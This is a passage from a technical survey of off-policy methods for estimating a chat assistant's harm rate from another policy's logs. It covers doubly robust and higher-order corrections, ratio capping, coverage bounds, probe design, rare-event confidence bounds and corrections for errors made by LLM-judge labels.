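With full persistence, the product returns to its one-response value. The last row is close to the worst possible, because van der Laan and Kallus prove that the root-mean-square residual, averaged over the target policy's visits, is at most (1 + √γ) times the error in Q̂.

If a model underestimates the danger of every session in which an agent can run shell commands, its error persists, because the agent usually still has that access on the next turn. Errors change with each message when the model's estimates shift with incidental wording. Once the rounds of fitted Q-evaluation have converged, its residuals tend to be small, because the expected residual is the error of a single regression, while the error in Q̂ accumulates over many turns.

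The difference is large in the two-state conversation. When the ratio for sensitive turns is 20% too small, its root-mean-square error over the log is 0.11. Multiplying this by the root-mean-square residual, 0.0024, gives 0.00026, almost exactly the actual bias. Multiplying it by the error in Q̂, 0.13, gives 0.014, more than twice the harm rate.

An analyst can check the residuals but not the error in Q̂. They can group held-out turns by features such as topic, tool access or predicted harm, then average the residuals in each group to estimate its δ. Small averages are encouraging, although positive and negative residuals in the same group can cancel out.

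### Experiments with spoiled functions

Kallus and Uehara tested the estimates in Taxi, a finite-state task in which a cab collects and delivers passengers. They added normal noise with mean 1 and variance 1 to either Q̂ or the state part of the ratio. They set γ = 0.98, used a single run of 50,000 to 400,000 steps, and repeated each test 200 times. At 400,000 steps, the corrected estimate had the lowest mean squared error in every setting. It did much better than the plug-in estimate when Q̂ was noisy and about as well otherwise. In shorter runs, reweighting the rewards by a ratio without added noise sometimes did better than either estimate, provided the two policies overlapped well.

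The tie with an unspoiled Q̂ is weak evidence about the correction, because Q̂ came from a table fitted to the same run. The correction should therefore be zero once the Bellman updates have converged, even with a spoiled ratio. The test with a spoiled Q̂ was also fairly easy, because noise with mean 1 shifts the plug-in estimate by 0.02, and any ratio that averages 1 over the run removes a uniform shift. None of the settings spoiled both Q̂ and the ratio.

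Tang and colleagues tested the correction with poor estimates of both the value function and the target policy's visit shares. Their Taxi task had 2,000 states and six actions, with γ = 0.99, runs of 600 steps and 1,000 repetitions. They fitted a poor version of each function from a small sample and a good version from a larger one, then blended the two in different proportions. When both functions were poor, the plug-in and reweighted estimates stopped improving as the number of runs grew, because bias dominated their error. The corrected estimate kept improving and did as well as an estimate from the target policy's own runs. Improving either function further reduced the corrected estimate's bias. The two policies were successive versions from the same training process, so they probably overlapped much more than two releases of a language model would.

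Other tests used neural networks, whose errors came from fitting rather than added noise. Kallus and Uehara used 50 to 400 CartPole runs of 1,000 steps and fitted both functions by minimax methods, with 40 repetitions. The corrected estimate generally had a clearly lower error than the plug-in estimate. They report one exception, with 200 runs and a target policy that chose its preferred action more consistently than the logging policy did. An earlier CartPole study by Uehara and colleagues did not compare the two estimates.

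Tang and colleagues ran two more control tasks with continuous states, pushing a puck up the side of a valley and balancing an inverted pendulum. They set γ = 0.995, used runs of 1,000 steps, and trained the networks on 200 separate runs. In both tasks the corrected estimate had much less bias and a lower mean squared error than the plug-in estimate. When they divided the same number of steps into fewer, longer runs, the corrected estimate's error did not grow, but the variance increased for a doubly robust estimate that multiplies weights along each run.

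An effective horizon of 200 steps is easily long enough that the worst-case product could have cancelled the gain. A likely reason it didn't is that a puck or a pendulum moves only slightly in one step, so a smooth network's error changes little from one step to the next. A single message can change a conversation much more, so the results may not carry over to chat logs.

### Correcting the value function first

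If the product of two errors is too large, an analyst can reduce one of them before computing the correction. *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) applies the one-step correction to Q̂ itself. This requires a third nuisance function, the conditional ratio τ(s, a; s₀, a₀). It is how often the target policy reaches the pair (s, a) after starting from (s₀, a₀), divided by how often that pair appears in the log. Averaging τ over the opening situations and the target policy's first actions gives the ordinary visitation ratio ω.

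1. Split the conversations, and fit Q̂, ω̂ and τ̂ on one part.
2. On the other part, replace each prediction Q̂(s₀, a₀) by

   Q̂(s₀, a₀) + [1/(1−γ)] × average of τ̂(S, A; s₀, a₀) × (H + γV̂(S′) − Q̂(S, A))

3. Repeat step 2 with the improved predictions if necessary, using different logged turns for each round and averaging over the possible combinations of turns.
4. Put the final predictions into the usual doubly robust formula with ω̂.
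5. Swap the parts, average the results, and compute an interval from the sample variance.

Step 2 treats every conversation as if it started with s₀ and a₀, so it has the same double robustness as the ordinary correction. Suppose that in the two-state conversation both ratios are 20% too small for sensitive turns. Step 2 then removes 80% of the error in every value of Q̂, and the final correction removes 80% of the remaining error. The bias is 0.00127 with no correction, 0.00025 with the ordinary correction alone, and 0.00005 with one round of step 2 added.

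Let the errors in Q̂, τ̂ and ω̂ shrink like n to the powers −α_Q, −α_τ and −α_ω. The order m is one more than the number of times the analyst applies step 2, so m = 1 is the ordinary correction. The bias becomes negligible beside the sampling error if

α_Q + (m − 1)α_τ + α_ω > 1/2

If all three functions converge at the same rate, n^(−r), then r must be above 1/4 for m = 1, above 1/6 for m = 2 and above 1/8 for m = 3. With a million records and r = 0.2, the bias is 0.004 for m = 1, 0.00025 for m = 2 and 0.000016 for m = 3. The estimate is also consistent if any one of the three functions is right. In large samples its variance still reaches the efficiency bound.

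Shi and colleagues tested the intervals on a three-state problem with γ = 0.95, adding errors of known size to the true functions. The ordinary 90% interval had the right coverage when the errors shrank like n^(−1/2), but not when they shrank like n^(−1/4) or n^(−1/6), while the higher-order interval had the right coverage at all three rates. In CartPole and a simulation of diabetes care, with random forests for Q̂, the ordinary corrected interval covered the true value less often than stated, and the higher-order interval reached its stated coverage in every setting.

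The gain was smaller for point estimates. The plug-in estimate had the most bias and the higher-order estimate had the least, but the two corrected estimates had similar root-mean-square errors, which were generally lower than the plug-in's. The extra rounds are therefore mainly useful for intervals, although the higher-order intervals were slightly wider than the ordinary ones. Computing time grows exponentially with m. With 10,000 held-out turns, m = 3 already involves about 50 million pairs, although an analyst can average over a random sample of them.

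The conditional ratio τ is the main obstacle. It depends on two situations and two actions, and Shi and colleagues expect it to be much harder to learn than ω. They did not check the accuracy of their estimates of τ in their experiments because the true ratio was too difficult to compute. Their theory assumes that τ is bounded. By definition, τ(s₀, a₀; s₀, a₀) is at least (1−γ) divided by the share of logged turns with that situation and action. If the share is one in a million and γ = 0.99, τ is at least 10,000, so the method needs a much coarser description of the state than a conversation's full text.

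### Optimality beyond a single response

Jin and Syrgkanis show that no procedure using black-box fits can do much better than doubly robust correction in the worst case, but their result concerns the effect of a single action. Kallus and Uehara's efficiency bound covers infinite horizons, but it limits the variance of regular estimators and does not give the smallest possible bias when both fitted functions converge slowly.

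A one-response problem is the special case γ = 0, so a method meant for every discount factor is still subject to the one-response limit there. But that special case doesn't determine how the best achievable error grows with the horizon, or whether it depends on the error in Q̂ or on the much smaller residual. Citing the one-response result for a long-run harm rate therefore extends it beyond what Jin and Syrgkanis proved. The higher-order method doesn't contradict their result, because it uses a third fitted function.

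### Deciding whether to correct

An analyst should choose which estimate to report before seeing the correction, because correcting only when the correction looks large makes the usual interval too narrow. In the table, "good" means that the ratio balances held-out turns and no small group of turns has most of the weight.

| Learner for Q | Quality of the ratio | Horizon | Whether to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
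| Table or linear model, with the ratio built from the same features and turns | Any | Any | No need, because the correction is zero |
| Small parametric model with strong outside evidence that it is right | Any | Any | Not for accuracy, though a large correction is evidence against the model |
| Splines or a similar basis, with enough terms for a smooth Q | Good | Any | Optional; the two estimates should nearly agree |
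| Network, boosted trees or random forest | Recorded reply probabilities | One response | Yes, once the likely bias exceeds the added noise |
| Network, boosted trees or random forest | Good | Up to about 20 turns | Yes; use the ordinary interval only if the product of errors is plausibly below the sampling error |
| Network, boosted trees or random forest | Good | 100 turns or more | Yes if grouped residuals are small; otherwise report both estimates, without an ordinary interval |
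| Network, boosted trees or random forest | Rough, but probably within a factor of two where residuals are large | Any | Usually, for the point estimate only |
| Network, boosted trees or random forest | Fails to balance held-out turns, or a few turns have most of the weight | Any | Not for the main estimate; collect better logs or narrow the question |

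## When the logs miss situations the new policy reaches

Even when a company randomises an assistant's replies, its logs may miss situations that a new policy leads to, because those situations depend on all the earlier replies. For example, a two-week trial has no records of people who have relied on the assistant for six months, however carefully the company assigned participants.

The same thing can happen within a conversation. In the two-state conversation, where the old policy engages in 52% of sensitive turns and the new one in 82%, the weight for a single reply never exceeds 1.58. But if the danger depends on how long a sensitive spell has lasted, the state has to include the spell's length. A spell reaches its eleventh turn only if the policy engages ten times in a row, which happens in 0.14% of the old policy's spells and 14% of the new policy's.

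| Turn of the spell | Logged turns per million | Discounted turns per million under the target policy | State part of the visitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19,200 | 17,900 | 0.93 |
| 5th | 1,400 | 7,800 | 5.5 |
| 10th | 53 | 2,700 | 51 |
| 20th | 0.08 | 340 | 4,400 |

The ratio grows by a factor of 1.56 with each turn and has no upper limit.

### When the correction adds more noise than it removes bias

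Suppose a group of situations and actions makes up a small share p of the log and a share d of the target policy's turns, with the same visitation ratio throughout. If the residuals of Q̂ in this group average r, the plug-in estimate is off by d × r. Correcting it adds a standard error of about d × σ/√(np), where σ is the root-mean-square residual. The factor d cancels when the two are compared, so the correction lowers the root-mean-square error only if the expected number of records in the group, np, is above (σ/r)².

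Suppose the model predicts a 6% chance of harm for engaging replies late in a spell and the true chance is 10%. Then r is 0.04, σ is 0.30, and the log needs about 57 such records. In a log of a million turns, only the first eight turns of a spell each meet this requirement. The log has about a 7% chance of containing any twentieth turn. If it does contain one, and the reply engages and causes harm, that record's weight of about 7,000 would raise the estimate by about 0.0066, more than the whole harm rate of 0.0057 in the original example.

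The average squared ratio is infinite here because the squared ratio grows faster from turn to turn than the log's share of turns shrinks. Van der Laan and colleagues note that regular estimation at the root-n rate requires the ratio to have finite variance. Such estimation is therefore impossible here, even if the ratio is known exactly.

### Capping the ratio

In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, Mehrabi and Wager (2024) replace the usual assumption that the state ratio is bounded with a limit on how often it is large. Overlap is δ-weak if, for some constant C and every x, the share of logged turns whose state ratio is at least x is no more than C/x^(1+δ). A larger δ means extreme ratios are rarer.

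Their truncated doubly robust estimator caps the state part of the ratio at a level τ:

correction = (1/n) Σᵢ min(ω̂(Sᵢ), τ) × w(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) × (Hᵢ + γV̂(S′ᵢ) − Q̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ))

Here ω̂(s) is the state part alone, and w is the one-reply weight, which must be known and bounded. The cap limits the influence of any one record. It causes bias only where the expected residual of Q̂ isn't zero, so above the cap the estimate relies partly on the model. If the model understates harm in long spells, a capped correction recovers only some of the missing harm.

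The best cap rises with the length of the log, n. Mehrabi and Wager prove the rates in the table, which hold if the product of the errors in Q̂ and ω̂ shrinks at least as fast.

| δ | Cap | Root-mean-square error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | n^0.8 | n^(−0.2) | 32 times |
| 0.5 | n^0.67 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times |
| 1 | n^0.5 | √(log n / n) | slightly over 4 times |
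| Above 1 | n^0.5 or higher | n^(−0.5) | 4 times |

When δ is above 1, the average squared ratio is finite. With a suitable cap and a slightly stronger version of the product condition, the capped estimate then reaches the efficiency bound and is approximately normal. When δ is 1 or below, its error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. In the spell example, δ is about 0.47, so halving the error takes about nine times as much data.

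For the undiscounted long-run average, Mehrabi and Wager connect δ to how quickly the influence of the process's past fades. If the largest one-reply weight is e^ζ and the gap between any two starting distributions shrinks to at most e^(−1/t₀) of its size each turn, overlap is δ-weak with δ = 1/(ζt₀). When this δ is below 1, no estimator can guarantee a faster rate for every such process. In the spell example, ζ is 0.46 and t₀ is about 5 turns, so δ = 0.44. With the same reply weights, guaranteeing the root-n rate would require t₀ to be below about 2.2 turns.

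Their simulations tested the cap under extreme conditions. In a chain of 20 states, the ratio for the last state was 5¹⁹, or about 19 trillion, and capping gave a much lower mean squared error for logs of 500 to 62,500 steps. In a simulated queue, the uncapped estimate had higher variance and higher bias than the capped one. In theory the uncapped estimate has no bias when the ratio is exact, as it was in all the tests, so the apparent bias probably came from enormous weights too rare to show up in 5,000 runs. Capping may work less well when the ratio is fitted.

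An analyst won't know δ, but can compute the estimate at several caps. If the estimated harm rate keeps rising as the cap rises, rare situations probably contribute harm that Q̂ misses.

### Restricting the value function

If the length of a spell makes no difference to future harm, the weights don't need to adjust for it. Van der Laan and colleagues use this idea by restricting Q to a chosen class of functions, so the weights only have to balance the differences that functions in the class can express. Restricting Q to depend on the kind of turn and the reply, but not on the spell's length, brings the largest weight in the example back to 3.75.

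The restriction can apply to only part of Q. For instance, an analyst could learn the old model's Q flexibly from its large log and assume that the new model's Q differs from it by a linear function of a few features. The analyst would then use a small trial of the new model only to estimate that difference.

If the restriction is false, the method instead estimates the harm rate implied by the function in the class whose expected residuals have the smallest mean square over the log. Suppose the chance of harm is 6% on each of the first ten turns of a spell and 50% on each later turn, which makes the true harm rate 0.0109. The restricted Q has to treat all sensitive turns alike, and only 0.14% of those in the log come after the tenth turn of a spell, so the method assigns every sensitive turn a 6.06% chance of harm. As the log grows, the estimate converges to 0.0058 rather than 0.0109.

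The gap between the two rates is the average product of two terms. The first is the part of the immediate chance of harm that the restricted model cannot reproduce, and the second is the part of the visitation ratio that its weights cannot reproduce. The restriction therefore creates no gap if either term is zero. In the example, both are large in the same turns.

Estimating the restricted quantity also takes a second correction. The usual one relies on the true Q having an expected residual of zero everywhere, which isn't so for the best function in a false class. Let e(s, a) be that function's expected residual with its sign reversed. The weights τ(s, a) that replace the visitation ratio come from another function in the class, α, and equal the expected value of α(S, A) − γV_α(S′), where V_α averages α over the target policy's replies. With equal weight on every logged turn, the extra term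 is

−average of e(S, A) × (α(S, A) − γV_α(S′) − τ(S, A))

with estimates in place of e, α and τ. On the scale of the long-run rate, the analyst multiplies it by 1−γ. If the restriction is true, e is zero and the term disappears.

Van der Laan and colleagues simulated an A/B test in which the treatment increasingly moved users into states rare in the data. The unrestricted estimate became noisier and its intervals covered the true value too rarely, even with the exact ratio, while correctly restricted estimates stayed fairly stable. They also analysed a real trial that randomised activity and diet notifications for 287 people, with 179,165 recorded transitions and γ = 0.95. For the difference between a new notification policy and the trial's own, the standard error was 0.210 with a linear Q and 0.734 with flexible models of Q and the ratio. Neither estimate showed a clear difference between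 the policies. The smaller standard error is for the restricted quantity, so it isn't evidence that the linear estimate was closer to the truth.

### Stopping at the first uncovered situation

Another response is to count harm only until the target policy first reaches a situation and action that the log does not cover. Van der Laan and Kallus adapt fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation to do this. Let U be the first uncovered turn, with U infinite if there is none. The harm before it is

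J_cov = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[Hₜ × 1{t < U}]

where 1{t < U} is 1 before turn U and 0 from then on. Leaving out later turns can only remove harm, so J_cov is a lower bound on the harm rate. A lower bound is cautious when the outcome is a reward. For safety assurance it is on the wrong side, because the missing harm could be large.

The upper bound follows from assuming that every omitted turn is harmful. The discounted share of turns before U is m, and the share from U onward is

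1 − m = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(t ≥ U) = E[γᵁ]

Since H is never above 1, the omitted turns contribute at most 1 − m, and so

J_cov ≤ J(π) ≤ J_cov + (1 − m)

Suppose the log covers everything except turns after the tenth in a spell, and γ = 0.99. Those turns make up 1.2% of the target policy's discounted turns. But stopping at the first uncovered turn omits 18.4% of the discounted turns, because it also discards later turns that the log covers. The harm rate then has a lower bound of 0.0041 and an upper bound of 0.188. If other evidence showed that the chance of harm is at most 10% in any situation, the upper bound would fall to 0.0041 + 0.1 × 0.184 = 0.0225. We could certify a harm rate below 1% from the log alone only if the omitted share were below about 0.6%.

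A developer could also change the product so that it ends a conversation at the first uncovered situation. If an ended conversation causes no further harm, J_cov would be that product's actual harm rate.

With text, the analyst has to learn which situations the log covers. In each round of fitting, van der Laan and Kallus train a classifier to separate logged turns from the openings and next turns that the target policy would produce. The classifier rejects turns the log doesn't cover, and the method caps the ratio where coverage is thin. The average fitted weight over the log then estimates m. Capping removes visits from both J_cov and m, so both bounds remain valid apart from errors in the fit.

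### Estimating the effect of a small change

Instead of asking how harmful the new policy would be, an evaluator can ask how harm would change if the product moved slightly towards it. Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Marginal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, estimate this marginal effect over a fixed number of turns, T. Suppose each reply comes from the new policy with probability ε and from the old one otherwise. The marginal effect is the rate at which expected total harm changes with ε, starting from ε = 0:

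Θ = Σₜ γᵗ E[(w(Sₜ, Aₜ) − 1) Γₜ]

where Γₜ is the observed harm from turn t onward, discounted back to turn t. There is no product of weights. The chance of replacing two particular replies is ε², which is negligible when ε is small, so only the effects of replacing one reply at a time matter.

The doubly robust version starts with a prediction and corrects it at every turn:

Θ̂ = average of Σₜ γᵗ [ Σₐ (π(a | Sₜ) − b(a | Sₜ)) q̂ₜ(Sₜ, a) + (w(Sₜ, Aₜ) − 1)(Γₜ − q̂ₜ(Sₜ, Aₜ)) ]

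Here q̂ₜ predicts later harm if the *old* policy continues after turn t. The log contains those outcomes, so an analyst can fit q̂ₜ by ordinary regression on the history and the reply. This requires neither a Bellman equation nor a Markov assumption, but the log must record everything that influenced the old policy's choices.

Lai and Wager tested the estimator on small shifts in a continuous action, using a process in which a hidden regime affected both outcomes and later observations. With 1,000 trajectories and five observed variables, lengthening the run from 2 to 10 steps raised the root-mean-square error from 0.10 to 1.01 for the corrected estimate and from 0.22 to 10.74 for the uncorrected one. Intervals around the corrected estimate covered the true effect 94–96% of the time. Error still grows with the horizon, partly because the effect is a sum over turns, but it doesn't grow exponentially.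 The method also doesn't solve the problem that the weight for a single long text reply can be enormous.

A marginal effect predicts the result of a large change poorly. In the original two-state conversation, the old policy's discounted harm rate is 0.00235 and the slope is 0.00138. For ε = 0.1, the slope predicts a rate of 0.00249, close to the exact rate of 0.00250, but for full replacement it predicts 0.0037 when the exact rate is 0.0057. Sending 10% of users to the new model also counts as a large change, because those users get the new model at every turn.

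### Collecting new data with probes

None of these methods can recover what happens in situations the log doesn't contain. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, add a limited number of new runs, called probes, and choose the probe policy to fill gaps in the log. They measure the mismatch between the combined data and the target policy by

Ψ(q) = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

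where d is the target policy's discounted share of visits, q is the combined data's share, and the sum runs over situations and actions. Ψ is 1 when the two match, and infinite if the data omit something the target policy does. For a fixed probe policy and sufficiently accurate estimates of d and q, the mean squared error is at most a constant times Ψ/n, with n the number of runs.

A probe can reach the twentieth turn of a sensitive spell only by going through the first nineteen. The design therefore includes flow constraints, which require the probes' visit shares to satisfy the same balance equation as the target policy's. For a finite set of situations, the procedure is as follows.

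1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all data so far, and use them to predict d.
2. Find the visit shares x for the new probes that minimise the mismatch of the combined data, subject to the flow constraints. This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it.
3. Run the policy that chooses action a in situation s with probability x(s, a)/Σ x(s, a′), where the sum is over all actions a′.
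4. Repeat with updated estimates until the budget runs out. Li and colleagues use three rounds.
5. Weight the observed outcomes by d/q to estimate the target policy's value.

The last step uses weighting without the doubly robust correction, so errors in the estimated visit shares pass directly into the result, with no fitted Q to offset them. A doubly robust estimate could use the same combined data, but the only one Li and colleagues tested used the logs alone and took the older form, which multiplies weights along each run.

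They compared the designed probes with random ones and with running the target policy on three tasks. The first two were Gridworld, a 15-cell maze, and LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The third used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a driving simulator, with human drivers as the logging policy and a trained driving policy as the target. The table gives mean squared error for the first two tasks and 100 times the root-mean-square error for driving.

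| Task, logged runs + probes | Weighting, logs only | Doubly robust, logs only | Random probes | Target-policy probes | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 100 + 5 | 8.81 | 11.77 | 8.49 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
| Gridworld, 200 + 100 | 8.02 | 7.07 | 1.81 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 + 10 | 120.7 | 134.8 | 137.8 | 112.6 | 63.4 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 + 200 | 120.7 | 134.8 | 184.8 | 55.5 | 23.8 |
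| Driving, 1,000 + 50 | 3.82 | unstable | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| Driving, 1,000 + 200 | 3.86 | unstable | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| Driving, 500 + 100 | 4.03 | unstable | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

The true value in Gridworld is 3.016, so an estimator that always answered zero would have a mean squared error of 9.1. With 100 logged runs, weighting barely improved on that error and the doubly robust estimate did worse. Five designed probes cut the error about a hundredfold. In LunarLander, the typical error was still about 5 with 200 designed probes, when the true value was about 14. That experiment also standardised its inputs using 20,000 runs of the target policy, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

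In Gridworld, designing the probes helped most when there were few of them. With 100 or more, running the target policy did about as well and is much simpler. In the driving task, the two methods were about equal at 200 probes. At 100 probes, designed probes had clearly lower error with 2,000 logged runs (1.13 compared with 2.07) and with 1,000 (1.43 compared with 1.88), but not with 500. In LunarLander, designed probes still did clearly better at 200 probes.

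Probes also have to run in the same environment as the released system. This is easy to arrange in a driving simulator but hard with a chat assistant, because paid testers and simulated users may not react as real users do. Steering real users towards dangerous situations would risk causing the harm that the audit is meant to measure.

### Hidden state and changing users

Suppose the chance of harm jumps to 50% after the tenth turn of a spell, but the analyst's state records only whether a turn is ordinary or sensitive. A table fitted to a long log has an average residual of zero for every recorded situation and action. The visitation ratio for the recorded states also passes every balance check. The plug-in, weighted and doubly robust estimates all converge to 0.0058, but the true rate is 0.0109. The restricted Q gave the same wrong answer, but here the analyst doesn't know there is a restriction.

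The correction misses the error because it averages residuals over situations that look alike in the recorded state. If the log keeps whole conversations, grouping the residuals by spell length could expose the error, since a million turns would include about 58 from after the tenth turn of a spell. If the missing cause is outside the log, such as an earlier conversation on another account, no grouping of the records will reliably reveal it. Lai and Wager's marginal effect remains valid when hidden causes affect outcomes but not the old policy's choices, though it describes only small changes.

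Changes in user behaviour cause a similar problem. Suppose harm doesn't depend on spell length, but after the release people learn that the new model engages with sensitive topics. The chance that an ordinary turn leads to a sensitive one then rises from 2% to 4%, and the harm rate rises from 0.0057 to 0.0104. The old log doesn't include this change in behaviour, so none of the residuals computed from it would change.

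An analyst can test for drift within the log by fitting the models on its first half and checking the residuals on its second half, but detecting a reaction to the new model requires data from people using it.

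## Rare harms, imperfect labels and confidence intervals

Even a log that covers every situation the new policy reaches may contain only a handful of harmful records. Evaluators of average reward seldom have this problem. If half of all conversations end with a satisfied user, 100 independent conversations are enough to estimate that share with a standard error of 10% of its value. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses, the same relative precision requires about a million responses. Relative error is the better measure here because, as *Safe Start* (2026) points out, the estimate of a rare probability from a small sample will usually be exactly zero. That estimate has a small absolute error but doesn't indicate how small the probability is.

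### The standard error of a rare harm rate

Using another policy's logs adds to the error. Let p be the target policy's harm rate, and suppose the analyst estimates it by averaging w × H over n logged responses. H is 0 or 1, so the average square of w × H is E_log[w²H]. One factor of w turns an average over the log into an average over the target policy's responses:

E_log[w²H] = E_target[wH] = p × w̄

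Here w̄ is the average weight of harmful cases under the target policy. The variance also subtracts p², which is negligible when harm is rare, so the standard error is about

√(p × w̄ / n)

Dividing by p gives a relative error of √(w̄/(np)). With p = 0.0001, n = 1,000,000 and w̄ = 10, this is about 32%, compared with 10% for a million responses from the target policy. If every harmful case has a weight of 10, the log contains about 10 of them instead of 100, and the relative error is about 1/√10. For the long-run rate, the visitation ratio replaces w, and unpredictable next states add noise.

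The effective sample size, the usual summary of the weights, can be high despite this problem. In the one-response example, where the new policy complies with 60% of sensitive requests and the logging policy with 20%, the effective sample size is 91% of the log. But every harmful record has a weight of 3, so the variance of the estimated harm rate is three times as large as with direct sampling from the new policy.

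A better harm model helps only if it can predict which replies will be harmful. Suppose the harmful replies all have the same weight and come from situations where the true chance of harm was 10%. Even a perfect model then removes at most a tenth of the variance, because no model could predict which replies in those situations would be harmful.

Direct testing also requires many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a Go2 robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to observe one failure and about 280,000 to observe 100.

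### When the log contains no harm

If a policy's harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent responses is (1−p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so when no harm is observed, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the harm rate. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero observed events do not imply zero risk. The bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

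When there are a few harms, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the highest harm rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing that many or fewer. With one harm in a million responses, the bound is 4.7 per million, and with two it is 6.3. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify reinforcement-learning policies and counts whole episodes, so several failures in one episode count once.

Neither bound applies directly when the log comes from another policy. But if the weights never exceed W, the target policy's harm rate is at most W times the logging policy's, because E_log[wH] ≤ W × E_log[H]. A log with no harm therefore gives an upper bound of 3W/n. In the one-response example W is 3, so 10,000 harmless records give a bound of 0.0009. Using the effective sample size of 9,100 in the 3/n rule would instead give 0.00033, which is too low if the harm is concentrated in the heavily weighted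 replies.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives a bound for weighted failures that uses both the sample variance and the largest possible weight, W. When the sample contains no failures, the sample variance is zero, so W determines the bound. W must be at least as large as the weight of every reply the old policy could have given, including replies that never appeared in the log. Without overlap, no finite W exists.

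When the log contains no harm, the usual large-sample interval fails because plain weighting gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. Resampling the log doesn't help, since every resample also contains no harm.

A developer can instead make failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from a version of a model amplified to fail far more often. One batch of 1,024 outputs contained 124 failures. The method then extrapolates to the ordinary model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. It also reweights the same failures as a cross-check. Reweighting doesn't need this assumption, but in any batch of practical size it can miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces.

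### Correcting the judge's labels

So far the harm labels have been correct. In practice, a language model often does the labelling, and small error rates matter a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses. It reports a harm rate of

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.0059

or 0.59%, almost six times the truth. Only 15% of the flagged responses are harmful. If a new model halved the true rate, the reported rate would fall only to 0.54%.

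One remedy, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the correct error rates, the estimated harm rate is (0.0059 − 0.005)/0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But an analyst who assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.6% gets a harm rate just below zero, and one who assumes 0.4% gets 0.21%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about half a million human labels.

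Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average directly. Humans label a random sample of the responses, and the estimate is

average judge label on all responses + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

Like the one-response doubly robust estimate, this estimate adds a model's average error on records with known outcomes to the model's prediction. Being chosen for human labelling corresponds to the action. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the estimate is a special case of the influence-function approach and is unbiased for any judge if the labelled records are a random sample. The labelling probability is known by design, much like a recorded reply probability.

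Removing the bias can still add a lot of noise. The tuned version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the judge's labels by a factor λ chosen to minimise the variance. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the judge above, with a million judged responses and 10,000 human labels. The last row uses a different labelling plan.

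| Method | Standard error (true rate 0.100%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.032% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.080% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.072% |
| Tuned version, λ = 0.15 | 0.029% |
| 1,750 labels on flagged responses and 8,250 on the rest | 0.012% |

Plain prediction-powered inference is worse here than ignoring the judge, because there are five false alarms for every real harm and each one adds noise. *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* (2024) describes how the method can do worse than the labels alone when predictions are poor or there are too few unlabelled records. Tuning prevents this loss in large samples, but with this judge it improves little on using the labels alone.

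Choosing which responses humans label helps much more. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends a two-stage design: the judge scores every response, then humans label more of the cases where the judge is a poor predictor. The last row allocates labels to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of harm within it. The analyst then estimates each group's harm rate and weights it by the group's share of all responses.

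Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the harms the judge misses. On average, the 8,250 unflagged responses contain only 0.8 such harms. If reviewers find none, the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound of 0.036% on the rate of missed harms. The flagged responses contribute about 0.09%, so the total harm rate could be nearly 0.13%, before allowing for sampling error among the flagged responses.

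Humans must therefore label some unflagged responses. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) notes that these corrections require every document to have a known, positive chance of being labeled. If reviewers see only flagged responses, no later calculation can recover the harms the judge missed.

### Human labels from another policy

A developer may have human labels for the old model's replies and only judge labels for the new model's. Applying the correction estimated on the old replies to the new ones assumes that the judge makes the same average error on both. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) show in *OTROPE* that the resulting bias equals the difference between the judge's average errors on the two models' replies.

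Suppose 0.1% of each model's replies are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them. The judge also flags 0.5% of the old model's harmless replies and 0.2% of the new model's. It therefore flags 0.29% of the new model's replies overall. The correction estimated from the old model's labels is −0.49 percentage points, so the corrected harm rate for the new model is −0.20%.

The doubly robust version multiplies each human-minus-judge error by w before averaging. This is the one-response formula with the judge as the harm model. Long replies can make these weights unusable, so Xiang and colleagues replace them with weights from optimal transport, which match old replies to new ones by meaning.

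Using one correction for several models is especially risky when comparing them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that if the judge's accuracy differs between two models, a shared correction biases the comparison by an amount proportional to 1/J, where J is the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. In simulations with J = 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared Rogan–Gladen correction was worse than no correction. In a test on exam questions, a shared correction gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) sets aside some human labels for each target policy to check whether the calibration still holds for that policy.

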